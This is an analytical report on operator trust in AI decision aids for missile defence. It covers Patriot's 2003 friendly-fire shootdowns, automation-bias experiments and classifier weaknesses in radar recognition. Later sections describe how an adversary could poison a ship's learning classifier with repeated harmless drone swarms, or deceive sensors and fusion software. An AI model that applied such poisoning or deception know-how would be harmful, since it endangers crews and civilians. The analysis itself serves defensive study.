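An intercontinental missile, probably with a nuclear warhead, is heading for the continental United States. Sensors detect and track it, and C2BMC passes the tracks on. Military leaders choose a response by following their concept of operations (CONOPS), the standing procedures they and their crews have trained on. AI software in the same network uses the same information to recommend a different response, but the operators follow their procedures.

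The students drew a fault tree for this situation. The losses at the top are deaths and damage from the missile, and possibly from the interceptors. Below them are four hazards: a slow response, an ineffective countermeasure, the wrong object selected, and an intercept at the wrong place or time. Under each hazard, the students separated the users' failures from the AI's, which gave 15 failure modes. Two of the AI's failures each appear under two hazards, so 13 are distinct.

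They then rated each failure mode by its likelihood and its impact, using five levels for each.

| Hazard | Failures by users | Failures by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Slow response | Deciding too late (high); mishandling timed procedures with the AI (low) | Recommending too late (low); failing to update a recommendation (low) |
| Ineffective countermeasure | Facing conflicting recommendations (high) | Miscalculating the countermeasure (moderate); mishandling a misfire (moderate) |
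| Wrong object selected | Using outdated procedures (low); having limited training (moderate) | Miscalculating the impact (moderate); missing an error in a subsystem (moderate) |
| Wrong place or time of intercept | Delaying because recommendations conflict (high); using poor procedures or training (moderate) | Miscalculating the impact (high); failing to update a recommendation (high) |

Five of the ratings were high, six moderate and four low. The students rated deciding too late worst, giving it the highest level for both likelihood and impact. They reasoned that leaders whose answer differed from the AI's would probably lose time, and that lives depended on speed. They thought conflicting recommendations were fairly likely, because people and software might reason by different processes, and critical, because a user who distrusts the AI might choose the wrong response. They also explained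 the two high-rated AI failures by saying that the software might not be following the users' process. All five high ratings therefore stem from disagreement between people and software.

Most of the remedies try to prevent that disagreement. Commanders would update the CONOPS at least once a year, train users when they join and every year afterwards, and set a required reaction time. Engineers would program the AI to follow the current CONOPS and take users' own recommendations into account. If a user did not respond within the set time, the software would refresh its recommendation and alert the user to the change. The alert could cause delay, since a crew that expects a better recommendation in a few seconds has a reason to wait.

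### Checking the ratings

The students called the risks "unquantifiable" because the system was hypothetical. They relied on their own experience, much of it with the Risk Management Framework, a US government process designed mainly to protect information systems. Their judgement can suggest which problems to examine first, but it gives no estimate of how often they would happen.

Some of the ratings also contradict each other. The students consider the AI unlikely to fail to update its recommendation when they discuss response time, and rate the risk low, but they consider the same failure more likely and rate the risk high when they discuss the place and time of the intercept. The consequences could differ between the two hazards, but the software's chance of failing to update should be the same.

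The misfire calculation has a high rating in the text but a moderate one in the summary table. Using the text's rating would give six high ratings and five moderate ones. A late recommendation from the AI appears as a low risk in one closing list and a high risk in another.

The rating of the overall risk from operators' mistrust varies even more. In one passage of the conclusions, conflicting guidance has a medium likelihood and a minor impact. Two pages later, the trust deficit has a medium-low likelihood and severe consequences, but the final chart puts its severity at 2 out of 5. The chart's severities for the three scenarios are 2, 3 and 4, the same numbers the text gives for their likelihoods, so the students may have swapped the axes. A manager could not tell from these ratings whether mistrust is a minor problem or could lead to the loss of a city.

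The students averaged the 15 ratings and called the scenario's overall risk "moderate". The average is about 2.07 if low counts as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3. But adding new failure modes can lower the average without reducing the existing dangers. Twenty more failure modes rated low would lower it to 1.46, which is closer to low than to moderate.

A calculation that combined the failures would go the other way. Suppose that each of the 15 had a 5 per cent chance of happening, independently of the others, and that any one of them would let the missile through. The chance of at least one failure would be:

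1 − 0.95^15 ≈ 0.54, or 54 per cent

This figure is only an illustration, because real failures would not be independent and some would be recoverable. Still, averaging hides the possibility of a nuclear impact in this scenario.

### A second opinion that always agrees

Making the AI follow the CONOPS would remove the disagreement behind the high ratings. It might also remove much of the AI's value.

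Suppose that the procedures lead to the wrong response in 5 per cent of attacks, and that an independent AI is also wrong 5 per cent of the time. In 400 simulated attacks, each would be wrong 20 times, but both would be wrong in the same attack only once. They would disagree in 38 attacks, and the AI would be right in 19 of these, giving the crew a chance to catch 19 of the procedures' 20 errors. An AI that copied the procedures would make the same 20 errors and never disagree, so its agreement would be no evidence that a response was right, though a crew might take it as confirmation.

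Disagreement helps only if the crew can find out whether the AI or the procedures are right. In the other 19 cases the procedures are correct, and a crew that switches to the AI's recommendation makes things worse. If the crew has no time to investigate, the disagreement only delays them, which is what worried the students. The assumption of independence is also optimistic, because the people and the software in the scenario use the same tracks, so a bad track could mislead both.

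Feeding the crew's recommendations into the AI has a similar drawback. If the AI gives weight to what the crew believes, its answer will move towards that belief, and the crew may then mistake the answer for independent support.

A more promising design would have people and software follow the same rules about what they may engage and what they must protect, but have the software estimate the facts independently. The software would show the crew where its answer departs from the procedures and why. Commanders would decide beforehand what the crew should do if a disagreement remained at the last useful moment to fire. Exercises could measure how often the software's objections were correct and whether they were worth the time.

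### The branch the fault tree lacks

The students' missile-defence tree covers operators who trust the system too little, but not those who trust it too much. It has no branch in which the crew accepts the AI's recommendation and fires at a false track or a friendly aircraft. The students knew about this danger, since their general list of hazards includes mistaking a friend for a threat, another of their scenarios has a ship attacking harmless drones, and their conclusions warn about relying too much on the system. *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (2021), by Johnson, Miller and colleagues, who led the wider NPS project, lists both too little and too much trust as failure modes.

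This omission matters less for Ground-Based Interceptors, which fire at objects in space, than for Patriot.

Over-trust and a trust deficit can each cause either of the two basic errors, firing at something harmless or missing a real threat.

| What the system indicates | If the crew accepts it | If the crew rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| A real missile is a threat | Crew engages the missile | Missile may get through: trust deficit |
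| A friendly or non-existent object is a threat | Crew fires at it: over-trust | Crew holds fire |
| A friendly object is harmless | Crew holds fire | Crew may fire at it: trust deficit |
| A real missile is harmless, or no missile is there | Missile gets through: over-trust, if other evidence pointed to a missile | Crew may still engage the missile |

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) uses the usual names for the two errors that come from over-relying on automation. An error of commission is acting on wrong guidance, and an error of omission is failing to act because the automation gave no alert. A failure to act counts as over-trust only if the crew had other evidence, because otherwise it had no reason to doubt the system. The crew at Dhahran had no track of the incoming Scud, so its failure to fire was not over-trust.

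Real cases can be hard to place in such a table. Cruz and colleagues present *Vincennes* as a case of too much trust in Aegis, which they say labelled the airliner a fighter. Kahn and colleagues present it as a case of too little trust, saying that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the answer. Fogarty's inquiry doesn't fully support either version, because Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type and the crew supplied the label "F-14".

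The missing branch would have "an interceptor is launched at something that is not a threat" at the top. Below it, an AND gate would join two conditions, each with several possible causes.

1. The system presents a harmless or non-existent object as a threat.
   - A sensor produces a track with no object behind it.
   - The classifier labels a friendly aircraft, a decoy or a rocket stage as a missile.
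   - The software attaches another object's data to the track.
2. Nobody stops the engagement in time.
   - The crew does not check, because the system has usually been right.
   - The crew checks, but every display draws on the same faulty data.
   - Someone notices a contradiction but defers to the system or to a superior.
   - The crew misunderstands what its own command will do.
   - The time runs out.

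The loss of the US Navy F/A-18 in 2003 is a close example of this hazard. The Defense Science Board's public summary gave no specific cause, but *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) does. John Hawley is a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. By his account, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had kept the launchers on standby so that people could double-check before anything fired. When the false track appeared, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found the jet instead.

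The second look was a sensible safeguard, but in automatic mode the order to get ready also made the batteries fire. The officer either did not know which mode they were in or forgot under pressure. An analyst who studied only the classifier would have missed this cause.

### How Patriot crews came to over-trust

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the automatic logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A high risk of mistakes was acceptable in Safeguard because it would have been used only in a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and objects are much harder to tell apart.

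Hawley describes Patriot's automatic logic as "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles left too little time for the slower mode, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no accident, and the Army came home with great confidence in the system. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about this confidence, but it had no effect.

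After the two shootdowns of 2003, Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory for help in keeping crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes the investigation that followed. Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people who knew the system, and watching crews train and operate.

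The team traced the problem to Patriot's designers, who had automated many functions and expected operators to handle whatever the system could not, without checking whether people could do so. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, operators were left to monitor the engagement and override the software when its logic was wrong, which research and experience show is difficult. Patriot had sometimes misclassified tracks in tests, but the crews' training and procedures did not reflect this. Training consisted largely of drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in the most important positions.

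Hawley concluded that the crews who trusted Patriot in 2003 had largely done what the Army had taught them. He later wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, because the person at the console will approve whatever the system recommends.

This study covered two accidents and had no comparison group of crews who doubted a false track and held fire. Two of the 11 Patriot engagements (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft, but with so few engagements the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 52 per cent. It is also uncertain how long the Patriot crew had to decide in the Tornado case. Hawley puts it at under ten seconds and the British inquiry put it at about a minute, though the two figures may cover different parts of the engagement.

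The best evidence for Hawley's explanation comes from a 2006 test of revised Patriot software. The Army had tried to fix the faults from 2003 and had added a coordination centre with more people and better information about the air battle. Crews in the test still fired on friendly aircraft too often, and the conditions behind the 2003 mistakes recurred. The Army's evaluators found that the training standard did not prepare operators for the demands of the new version. Everyone involved knew about the danger by then, so ignorance could not explain the result. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

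Over-trust in Patriot in 2003 also led to distrust. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. There is often too little time to get such permission when a ballistic missile is on its way, so one more Scud could have been deadly. Hawley judged that the decision took Patriot out of the fight, and that it was lucky no more missiles came.

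Hawley wrote in *Controlling armed robots*, a comment for Armed Forces Journal, that the Army was slowly backing away from Patriot's fully automatic mode. But he did not want to abolish such modes, because a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who supervised the system too closely and did not let it act. How much a crew should trust its system therefore depends partly on the attack.

Hawley recommends that crews build trust gradually, learning from experience when the system works and when it needs closer checking, and that they practise on difficult cases that the automation gets wrong. He also recommends that designers test early versions with real operators while they can still change the design. Since 2003 the Army has added exercises based on the shootdowns and taught crews to question the system's classifications. In 2017 Hawley still thought that training was too short and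 that crew members moved to other jobs before they became proficient.

The yearly refresher courses that Cruz and colleagues propose would not meet this standard unless the content changed. A crew that repeats a drill in which the AI is always right becomes quicker at agreeing with it. Cruz and colleagues also say that events such as a 2020 Army demonstration in Arizona build confidence. AI helped to find, track and destroy aerial targets there with 98 per cent success, but that result should build confidence only for conditions like those on the test range.

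### Doubting the data and doubting the recommendation

An operator may reject a recommendation because they doubt the track behind it, suspecting that the object does not exist, is somewhere else, or has the wrong label. They may instead accept that a missile is coming but prefer a different interceptor, target or moment to fire.

The NPS scenario mainly concerns doubt about the recommendation, since nobody in it questions that a missile is coming. The two kinds of doubt have different remedies. To settle a doubt about the recommendation, the crew needs to compare the options and see why the software recommends one of them. An explanation of the software's reasoning can't settle a doubt about the data, because even the best choice of interceptor is a mistake if the track is false. For that, the crew needs to know which sensors detected the object, whether they are working, and whether anything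 else confirms the track.

Cruz and colleagues cite a 1993 study of Aegis cruisers by Kaempf, Wolf and Miller, who found that assessing the situation was harder for operators than engaging the threat. This suggests that doubts about the data may be the more important problem, and that software which only recommends a weapon leaves the harder task to the crew.

Crews are right to distrust the system when they have a specific reason to think it is working outside the conditions in which it has proved reliable. The reason could be a known equipment fault, a track that only one sensor supports, or a contradiction between sensors. The crew of *Gettysburg* should have been more distrustful of the ship's identification equipment, which was faulty. Unfamiliarity with the software is a weaker reason for distrust. So is advice that differs from the usual procedure, since a useful second opinion will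 sometimes differ.

How much doubt should stop a crew from firing depends on the cost of each error. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a real threat, *M* the loss from failing to engage a real threat, and *F* the loss from firing at something harmless. If the interceptor is sure to work and the crew has only one chance to decide, firing has the lower expected loss when:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

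If the two losses are equal, as they might be when a small missile threatens about as many people as an airliner carries, the crew should fire only when the object is more likely than not to be a threat. If a nuclear warhead would do 1,000 times as much harm as wasting an interceptor, the crew should fire when the probability is above about 0.1 per cent. The formula leaves out the size of the interceptor stock, which matters in a large attack.

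### Experiments on trust

Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's advice, and algorithm aversion is unjustified rejection of an algorithm's advice. Most research on both has come from outside the military. In *Trust or Bust*, Cools and Maathuis (2024) searched for research on trustworthy autonomous weapons and kept 45 of more than 10,000 results. More than half were position papers, which argue a case without running an experiment.

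Some of the newest evidence on people with military training comes from Kahn and colleagues, who tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Each cadet first tried to identify a military target, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. In a design like this, giving up a correct answer because of the algorithm's bad advice shows automation bias, while keeping a wrong answer despite its good advice shows algorithm aversion.

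The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, drawn from an earlier run of the same experiment. That run, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), had 9,000 participants in nine countries. In that larger sample, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias was strongest among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. A military that gives every operator a short introduction to AI may therefore move them from too little trust to too much.

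The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's, meaning that it more closely matched how good the advice was. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain this, but say they cannot prove it.

Other explanations are possible. The public took the test by 2023 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were more familiar. The cadets were all at an American academy, while the public came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been more careful or more interested than the rest. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and no lives depended on the answers. The results are therefore encouraging about future officers but only weak evidence of how a tired crew would act with one minute to decide.

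The question already arises in other military decisions. Kahn and colleagues report that US Central Command extensively used the Maven Smart System, software that helps identify targets, in the war against Iran. The software reportedly brought senior commanders information within minutes that had once taken hours or days to reach them.

#### Reliable machines and careless checking

Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. People have little reason to check a machine that is nearly always right, so they get little practice at catching its mistakes.

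A more accurate system can still be safer overall, even if its crew checks it less. Suppose one system gives 10 wrong recommendations in 100 and its crew catches six, leaving four errors. A second system gives one wrong recommendation in 100 and its crew catches none, leaving one error. The second system is safer as long as its accuracy holds. But if a new type of missile or an enemy's deception raises its error rate to 10 in 100, a crew that was meant to be the safeguard but has stopped checking will let all 10 errors through.

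Such effects are hard to study in realistic conditions. In 2022 the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory compared a highly reliable system with an unreliable one, mainly to find a dependable way to raise and lower trust in later experiments. Army researchers were still working on this basic method shortly before militaries began to use AI aids widely.

Some proposed solutions would use AI to monitor the crew. Johnson and colleagues suggest that an AI system could detect when an operator is inattentive, tired or misusing it. This might help during long, quiet shifts, but it would also create a new source of alarms for the crew to trust or ignore.

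#### False alarms and crying wolf

People who have heard many false alarms may trust a warning system less and respond late or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. This is a serious danger in missile defence because real attacks are so rare that nearly every alarm a crew hears in peacetime will be false.

Even a long run of false alarms proves little about the next one, as NORAD's 147 possible threats of 1979 and early 1980 show. If each alarm had an independent 2 per cent chance of being real, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of 147 false ones in a row:

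0.98^147 ≈ 0.05

By the usual statistical standard, the record therefore does not quite rule out a 1-in-50 chance that such an alarm is real. Even a much smaller chance of a nuclear attack would be too large to ignore.

Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms, but the system would miss more missiles. A better approach is to make alarms for weak, unconfirmed tracks look less urgent than alarms for tracks that several sensors support, so that the crew can learn to distrust the weak ones without dismissing the rest.

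#### Confidence figures and explanations

One common proposal is to show operators how confident the software is. Cruz and colleagues open their report with a fictional naval officer whose screen shows an inbound missile and an aircraft carrier as its target, followed by "(95%)". He hesitates and telephones his captain, and the system shoots the missile down without him. The story is meant to show the value of automation, but the display is badly designed, because the officer cannot tell whether the 95 per cent applies to the object being a missile or to the carrier being its target.

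A clearer label would solve only part of the problem. A figure of 95 per cent is well calibrated if the software correctly identifies about 95 of every 100 objects with that score. Engineers can check this only with objects whose identity they know, mostly from tests and simulations. If the enemy's missiles differ from those examples, or if friendly aircraft are far more common than they were in the tests, the figure may be badly wrong. The software also usually calculates the score as if the track were sound, so a high score should not reassure a crew that doubts the data.

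Explanations carry a similar risk. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs instead of obvious failures. The software may give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, and the crew may then find that answer more convincing. Asking operators whether an explanation increased their trust is therefore a poor test of the explanation.

A better test would give crews a mixture of right and wrong recommendations and count separately how many of each they accept. Suppose 90 recommendations in 100 are right. Without explanations, a crew accepts 80 per cent of the right ones and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. With explanations, those figures rise to 95 and 60 per cent. The crew's total mistakes fall from 20 to between 10 and 11, but the number of wrong recommendations it accepts rises from two to six. That might be a good trade-off for a crew defending a city against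 warheads, but for a Patriot crew beside a busy airport it could mean three times as many launches at friendly aircraft.

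## How bad data enters and what a learned component does with it

The scores and recommendations a crew sees depend on a sensor, a clock, a network and several programs, and any of these can introduce an error into the data. Data is untrusted when nobody has established its origin, integrity or accuracy well enough for the decision that depends on it. Untrusted data may still be good, but many faults produce data that looks normal, and a learned component tends to turn such data into an answer that also looks normal.

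### From the sensor to the recommendation

Every radar measurement contains some random error, or noise. If one measurement locates an object to within about 100 metres, averaging 25 measurements with independent errors reduces the error to about 20 metres, because averaging divides random error by the square root of the number of measurements. Noise makes a track jittery, although tracking software smooths out much of the jitter before operators see it. Accidental or hostile interference from another transmitter adds to the noise. Operators will probably notice strong interference, but mild interference only reduces the distance at which the radar detects small objects, and the screen shows no sign of an object the radar never detects.

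Averaging does not remove a constant error, such as a clock that runs late. A warhead in midcourse travels at about 7 kilometres a second. If two radars' clocks differ by a tenth of a second, their reports of the same warhead will be about 700 metres apart, and the fusion software may treat them as two objects. Engineers who checked the radars against an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second would see a gap of only 25 metres and might ignore it. Patriot's drifting clock at Dhahran was likewise more harmful against fast targets.

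Coordinate errors can go unnoticed in a similar way. If an antenna points a tenth of a degree away from the direction its software assumes, the position error is about 17 metres at a range of 10 kilometres and 1.7 kilometres at 1,000 kilometres. Clock and pointing errors both show up when two sensors disagree consistently about many objects. Both go unnoticed if only one sensor can see the object, and a clock error also goes unnoticed if every sensor takes its time from the same faulty source.

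Fusion software assigns reports to the same object largely based on how close together they are. If it fails to match two reports of one missile, it creates a duplicate track, and the battery may fire interceptors at a missile that does not exist. The duplicate is hard to recognize because two real missiles fired together would also produce tracks side by side. If the software matches reports wrongly, two tracks can swap objects. When a warhead and a spent rocket stage pass close to each other in the radar's view, the label "warhead" may end up on the stage. A sudden jump in a track would reveal the swap, but objects from the same missile move so similarly that both tracks can stay smooth.

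A message can also be correct but old. Software usually fills the gap by predicting where the object is now, so the symbol on the screen keeps moving as if measurements were still arriving. The prediction is good for a warhead coasting through space, because almost nothing but gravity acts on it. But a weapon that turned at five times the acceleration of gravity would be about 2.5 kilometres from its predicted position after ten seconds. An operator can detect the fault from the message's time stamp, if the display includes one, or when the symbol jumps as the next measurement arrives.

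A missing identification reply appears as the same blank whether the aircraft is hostile or, as on *Gettysburg*, the equipment is faulty. Test data in a live channel is hard to recognise because engineers deliberately make it realistic. A marker can identify a message as part of an exercise, but a program that converts the message to another format may drop the marker. In 1979, NORAD's simulated attack looked real until officers compared it with data from the sensors.

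An adversary can deceive a defence system even when its equipment is working correctly. A radar can measure a balloon decoy's position accurately, and the system can still wrongly conclude that the decoy is a warhead. Built-in tests will find no fault in the radar, so the deception can be detected only if another measurement fits that conclusion poorly.

An intruder in a network could instead alter data after a working sensor has produced it. Integrity checks would reveal a crude alteration, but they might not reveal a false message from a computer with valid credentials. Missile warning depends on satellites, for which intrusions are a documented problem. Peled, Aizikovich and colleagues collected more than 200 publicly reported incidents from 1962 to 2026 in *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity*, including some suspected or disputed ones. They found that intrusions into ground systems and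 interference with satellite navigation signals had both become more common. Many systems also use those signals to set their clocks. The researchers treat attacks on satellites' learned components as a future threat, separate from the kinds of attack confirmed by past incidents.

### Definite answers about unfamiliar objects

A typical learned classifier does not reject impossible values, such as a warhead in space that moves more slowly than a car, unless engineers add a rule to do so. It accepts any input in the right format and assigns probabilities that add up to 100 per cent across the categories in its training data.

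The usual method of dividing it explains how an unfamiliar object can get a high score. The classifier computes a number *s* for each category and converts these numbers into shares with a formula called softmax:

share of one category = e^*s* for that category / sum of e^*s* for all categories

Suppose a familiar warhead scores 4 for "warhead", 1 for "rocket stage" and 0 for "decoy". The formula gives "warhead" 94 per cent. Suppose an object unlike anything in the training data scores −4, −7 and −8. These low scores suggest that it matches none of the categories well. The formula still gives "warhead" 94 per cent, because only the differences between the scores affect the result, so a crew that sees only the label and percentage cannot tell the two cases apart.

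Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured a related problem using synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images of ground vehicles. An aircraft or satellite builds a SAR image of the ground from many radar echoes. Shaya trained a neural network to tell 40 types of civilian vehicle apart and tested it on images taken from a different angle above the horizon. The training data included some images from the test angle for 30 of the types and none for the other ten. Shaya rotated the types so that each was in the group of ten in turn.

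| Gap between training and test angle | Accuracy when no type had training images at the test angle | Accuracy on the ten missing types when the other 30 had them | Images of missing types that got the name of one of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71% | 69% | 26% |
| 30° | 41% | 29% | 69% |
| 45° | 22% | 9% | 90% |

At the larger gaps, the network did worse on the missing types when it had better data on the others. It seems to have learned that an image from the test angle must show one of the 30 types that had training images from that angle. At a gap of 45 degrees, it correctly identified 69 per cent of the images of those 30 types, so an operator who tested it on them would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on the missing types.

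Shaya describes the wrong answers as confident, but the published results count the names the network gave and omit its confidence scores. The network also could not answer "unknown". Even so, a missile defence could easily have similar gaps in its data, because its engineers may have measurements of their own test targets from many directions but of a foreign missile from only one.

### Accidental patterns and drift

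A classifier can use anything in the training data that separates the categories, even if it has nothing to do with the object. Shaya tested this on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used since the late 1990s. A network trained on whole images identified 99 per cent of the test vehicles. Shaya then blanked out the vehicle, leaving only a thin frame of ground around the edge of each image, and trained and tested the network again. It still identified 73 per cent of the vehicles, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

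*Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) deals with the same weakness, attributing roughly a third of a radar classifier's confidence score to the clutter around the target.

Such a shortcut works until the surroundings change. Shaya trained a network on images of vehicles in two simple scenes from a newer collection. It scored 97 per cent on fresh images from those scenes and 23 per cent in three new, cluttered scenes. When Shaya removed the background from both the training and the test images, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 31 per cent. The background had therefore contributed to the errors, but most of the loss remained without it. A larger model that had already trained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background slightly more and scored 17 per cent in the new scenes.

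A classifier could learn accidental features of its training data even if its sensor sees warheads against empty space, with no fields or buildings to mislead it. If most of the warheads in that data come from flight tests at one range, the classifier might rely on the viewing angle there or on some feature that the test targets share. Nobody has shown this publicly for a missile defence, and further tests at the same range would not reveal it.

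A classifier that worked well on delivery can also get worse because its inputs change, which engineers call drift. Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026), in *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, found marked differences even between collections of real thermal images. Each camera adjusts contrast automatically in its own way, so a drone looks different through different cameras. Ordinary maintenance, such as replacing a sensor or updating its software, could change a classifier's inputs in the same way.

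Engineers can easily measure drift when the correct answers arrive later, as they do for weather forecasts. In peacetime, engineers working on missile defence get almost no correct answers about enemy warheads. They may notice that the scores are changing but be unable to tell whether the scores are becoming less accurate.

### Labels that lose their uncertainty

An error becomes harder to find once the classifier passes its answer to other software. Suppose a track has a 90 per cent chance of representing a real object. Suppose also that the fusion software has a 90 per cent chance of having attached the right measurements to it, and that the classifier is right 80 per cent of the time when both conditions hold. The chance that everything is correct is then:

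0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.65, or 65 per cent

If the classifier's message contains only the word "warhead", the software that assigns interceptors will treat this object like one that is almost certainly a warhead. Including the classifier's 80 per cent would help, but that figure is too high because the classifier calculates it as if the track were sound.

Repeated data can also make an estimate too confident. Suppose a command post starts with even odds that an object is a warhead, and the classifier's output raises the probability to 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. If the same output then arrives through a second command post and the software counts it as a separate source, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent, without any new measurement.

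Systems that share labels may still act on them differently. In a fictional scenario by the think tank CNAS (2025), weapons share target classifications but may be unable to agree on what to do. One possible rule in the scenario is to call off a strike if any intelligence casts doubt on the original "foe" label, but software that receives only the label cannot apply this rule.

### Few real examples and many simulated ones

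*Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) notes that military developers often have only small, sensitive datasets, because the events are rare and the equipment is restricted. Missile defence is an extreme case and relies heavily on simulation. *Using a Kernel Adatron for Object Classification with RCS Data* (2010), which cites missile-defence research, also used simulated radar returns to classify objects.

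Simulated training data can work well. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers only on simulated radar images and tested them on the real images in MSTAR. They took 3D models of the ten vehicles from the internet, and their simulator made 21,600 images from them in about seven minutes. The classifiers identified about 86 per cent of the real vehicles.

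Accuracy depended on how the simulation modelled the ground. It fell to 78 per cent when the simulation left out radar waves that bounce between the vehicle and the ground, and adding a perfectly flat ground raised it only to 79 per cent. Mixing nine kinds of rough ground gave the best score, 87 per cent, and meant the researchers did not have to guess the right kind. Shaya's network reached 99 per cent after training on real images of the same vehicles.

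An earlier paper from the same line of work, *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022), reports more discouraging results. It used a public set of real and simulated images on which existing methods had scored about 90 per cent. The researchers made the test harder, so that the real vehicles no longer lined up exactly with the simulated ones, and for two types the 3D model no longer matched the real vehicle. The best score fell to 49 per cent, or 66 per cent when they shifted the training images at random. They considered even the harder test very favourable compared with real use.

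The mismatch in that experiment affected two of ten vehicle types. In missile defence, engineers should expect some mismatch for nearly every foreign warhead, because they can rarely compare their model with the real object.

Training on a few real examples may improve a detector more than training on thousands of simulated ones. Liiv and colleagues trained several detectors to find drones in thermal images and scored them from 0 to 1 on how well they found and outlined each drone. One mid-sized detector scored 0.47 after training on 20,000 synthetic images and 0.66 after training on 100 real ones. It scored 0.71 when trained on the synthetic images first and then the real ones. Most of the other detectors followed the same pattern, though one learned almost nothing from the real images alone.

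This comparison somewhat overstates the value of the 100 real images, because every detector had already trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs. The test images all contained drones and no birds, so the experiment could not measure how often a detector would mistake a bird for a drone. The experiment still suggests that developers should not expect a large amount of synthetic data to replace real measurements, though a defender may not have even one real example of a new enemy warhead.

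Real examples also have to resemble the case at hand. Shaya found that accuracy at a new viewing angle depended on how close the nearest training angle was. Training on more angles, with the total number of images fixed, did not improve accuracy.

A single accuracy figure can conceal gaps like these. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (Janssens and Middeldorp, 2026) describes an invented case in which a military buys a radar because it meets a target of 85 per cent accuracy in detecting small drones. The manufacturer trained it only on good-weather data, and an employee manipulated the figure. In a hailstorm the system triggers too early, and the defenders lose their base. Even without the manipulation, the figure would have described performance only in good weather.

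### An opponent who chooses the inputs

An average score is also a reliable guide to performance in use only if difficult cases occur about as often as they did in testing. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 99 of 100 kinds of warhead. If an enemy picks one at random, the classifier fails 1 per cent of the time. An enemy who knows which kind it misses can use that kind every time, raising the failure rate to 100 per cent.

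An opponent may also influence the training data. Cruz and colleagues, the NPS students, describe an Aegis destroyer in contested waters with software that learns from what the ship encounters. Earlier drone swarms that approached the ship were all harmless and probably there to watch it. When a much smaller swarm arrives, the software does not recognise it as a threat, and the drones attack. In a deliberate version of the scenario, an adversary first sends harmless swarms to teach the software to ignore them and later sends similar but hostile drones.

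An adversary could mislead the software with accurate records by controlling what the ship observes. Suppose the original training data contains 50 hostile swarms and 50 harmless ones that look alike. The software would give another such swarm a 50 per cent chance of being hostile. The adversary then sends 450 more harmless swarms of the same kind, and engineers add the ship's records of them to the data. The estimate falls to 50 in 550, or about 9 per cent. If the software alerts the crew only above 30 per cent, it will no longer alert them to such a swarm.

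The students' scenario combines two problems. The software might misjudge a swarm much smaller than the earlier ones simply because it is unfamiliar, and more varied training data could help with that. More examples would help much less with a hostile swarm that closely resembles the harmless ones, because the sensors may detect no difference until the drones attack.

A component with frozen parameters would change only when engineers retrained it on the ship's recordings, not during the patrol. The harmless swarms could still lead the crew to take later alarms less seriously.

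Cruz and colleagues, a group of students, list nine ways the system could fail in this scenario and rate three as high risks, five as moderate and one as low. They call the overall risk high, although the average of their ratings is much closer to moderate. One high risk is that the software uses "meaningless patterns". They propose better programming, regular updates and studies of how friendly forces behave.

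Some of their other remedies could help the adversary. They want updates on enemy tactics at least once a month, which might bring the harmless swarms into the training data sooner. They would keep old data where possible, but if storage ran out they would overwrite the oldest records first, and those might be the original examples of hostile swarms.

Ballistic missile defence faces a similar problem, because many of the foreign launches its sensors record are tests, and the testing country has some control over what others can observe.

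### Corrupt data and network security

Cruz and colleagues also rate corrupt or incorrect data as a high risk for computer systems in general, with a medium-high likelihood and a critical impact. They mainly have outdated data in mind, and their remedies are backups, reviews of system logs, and tests of each update before installation. These measures protect stored data and software. For example, a backup can restore a damaged threat database, and a log may reveal who changed it. They would not catch a radar that is currently reporting a false position, because no update is involved and a backup would store the false reading. To catch it, the system has to compare the reading with other live data.

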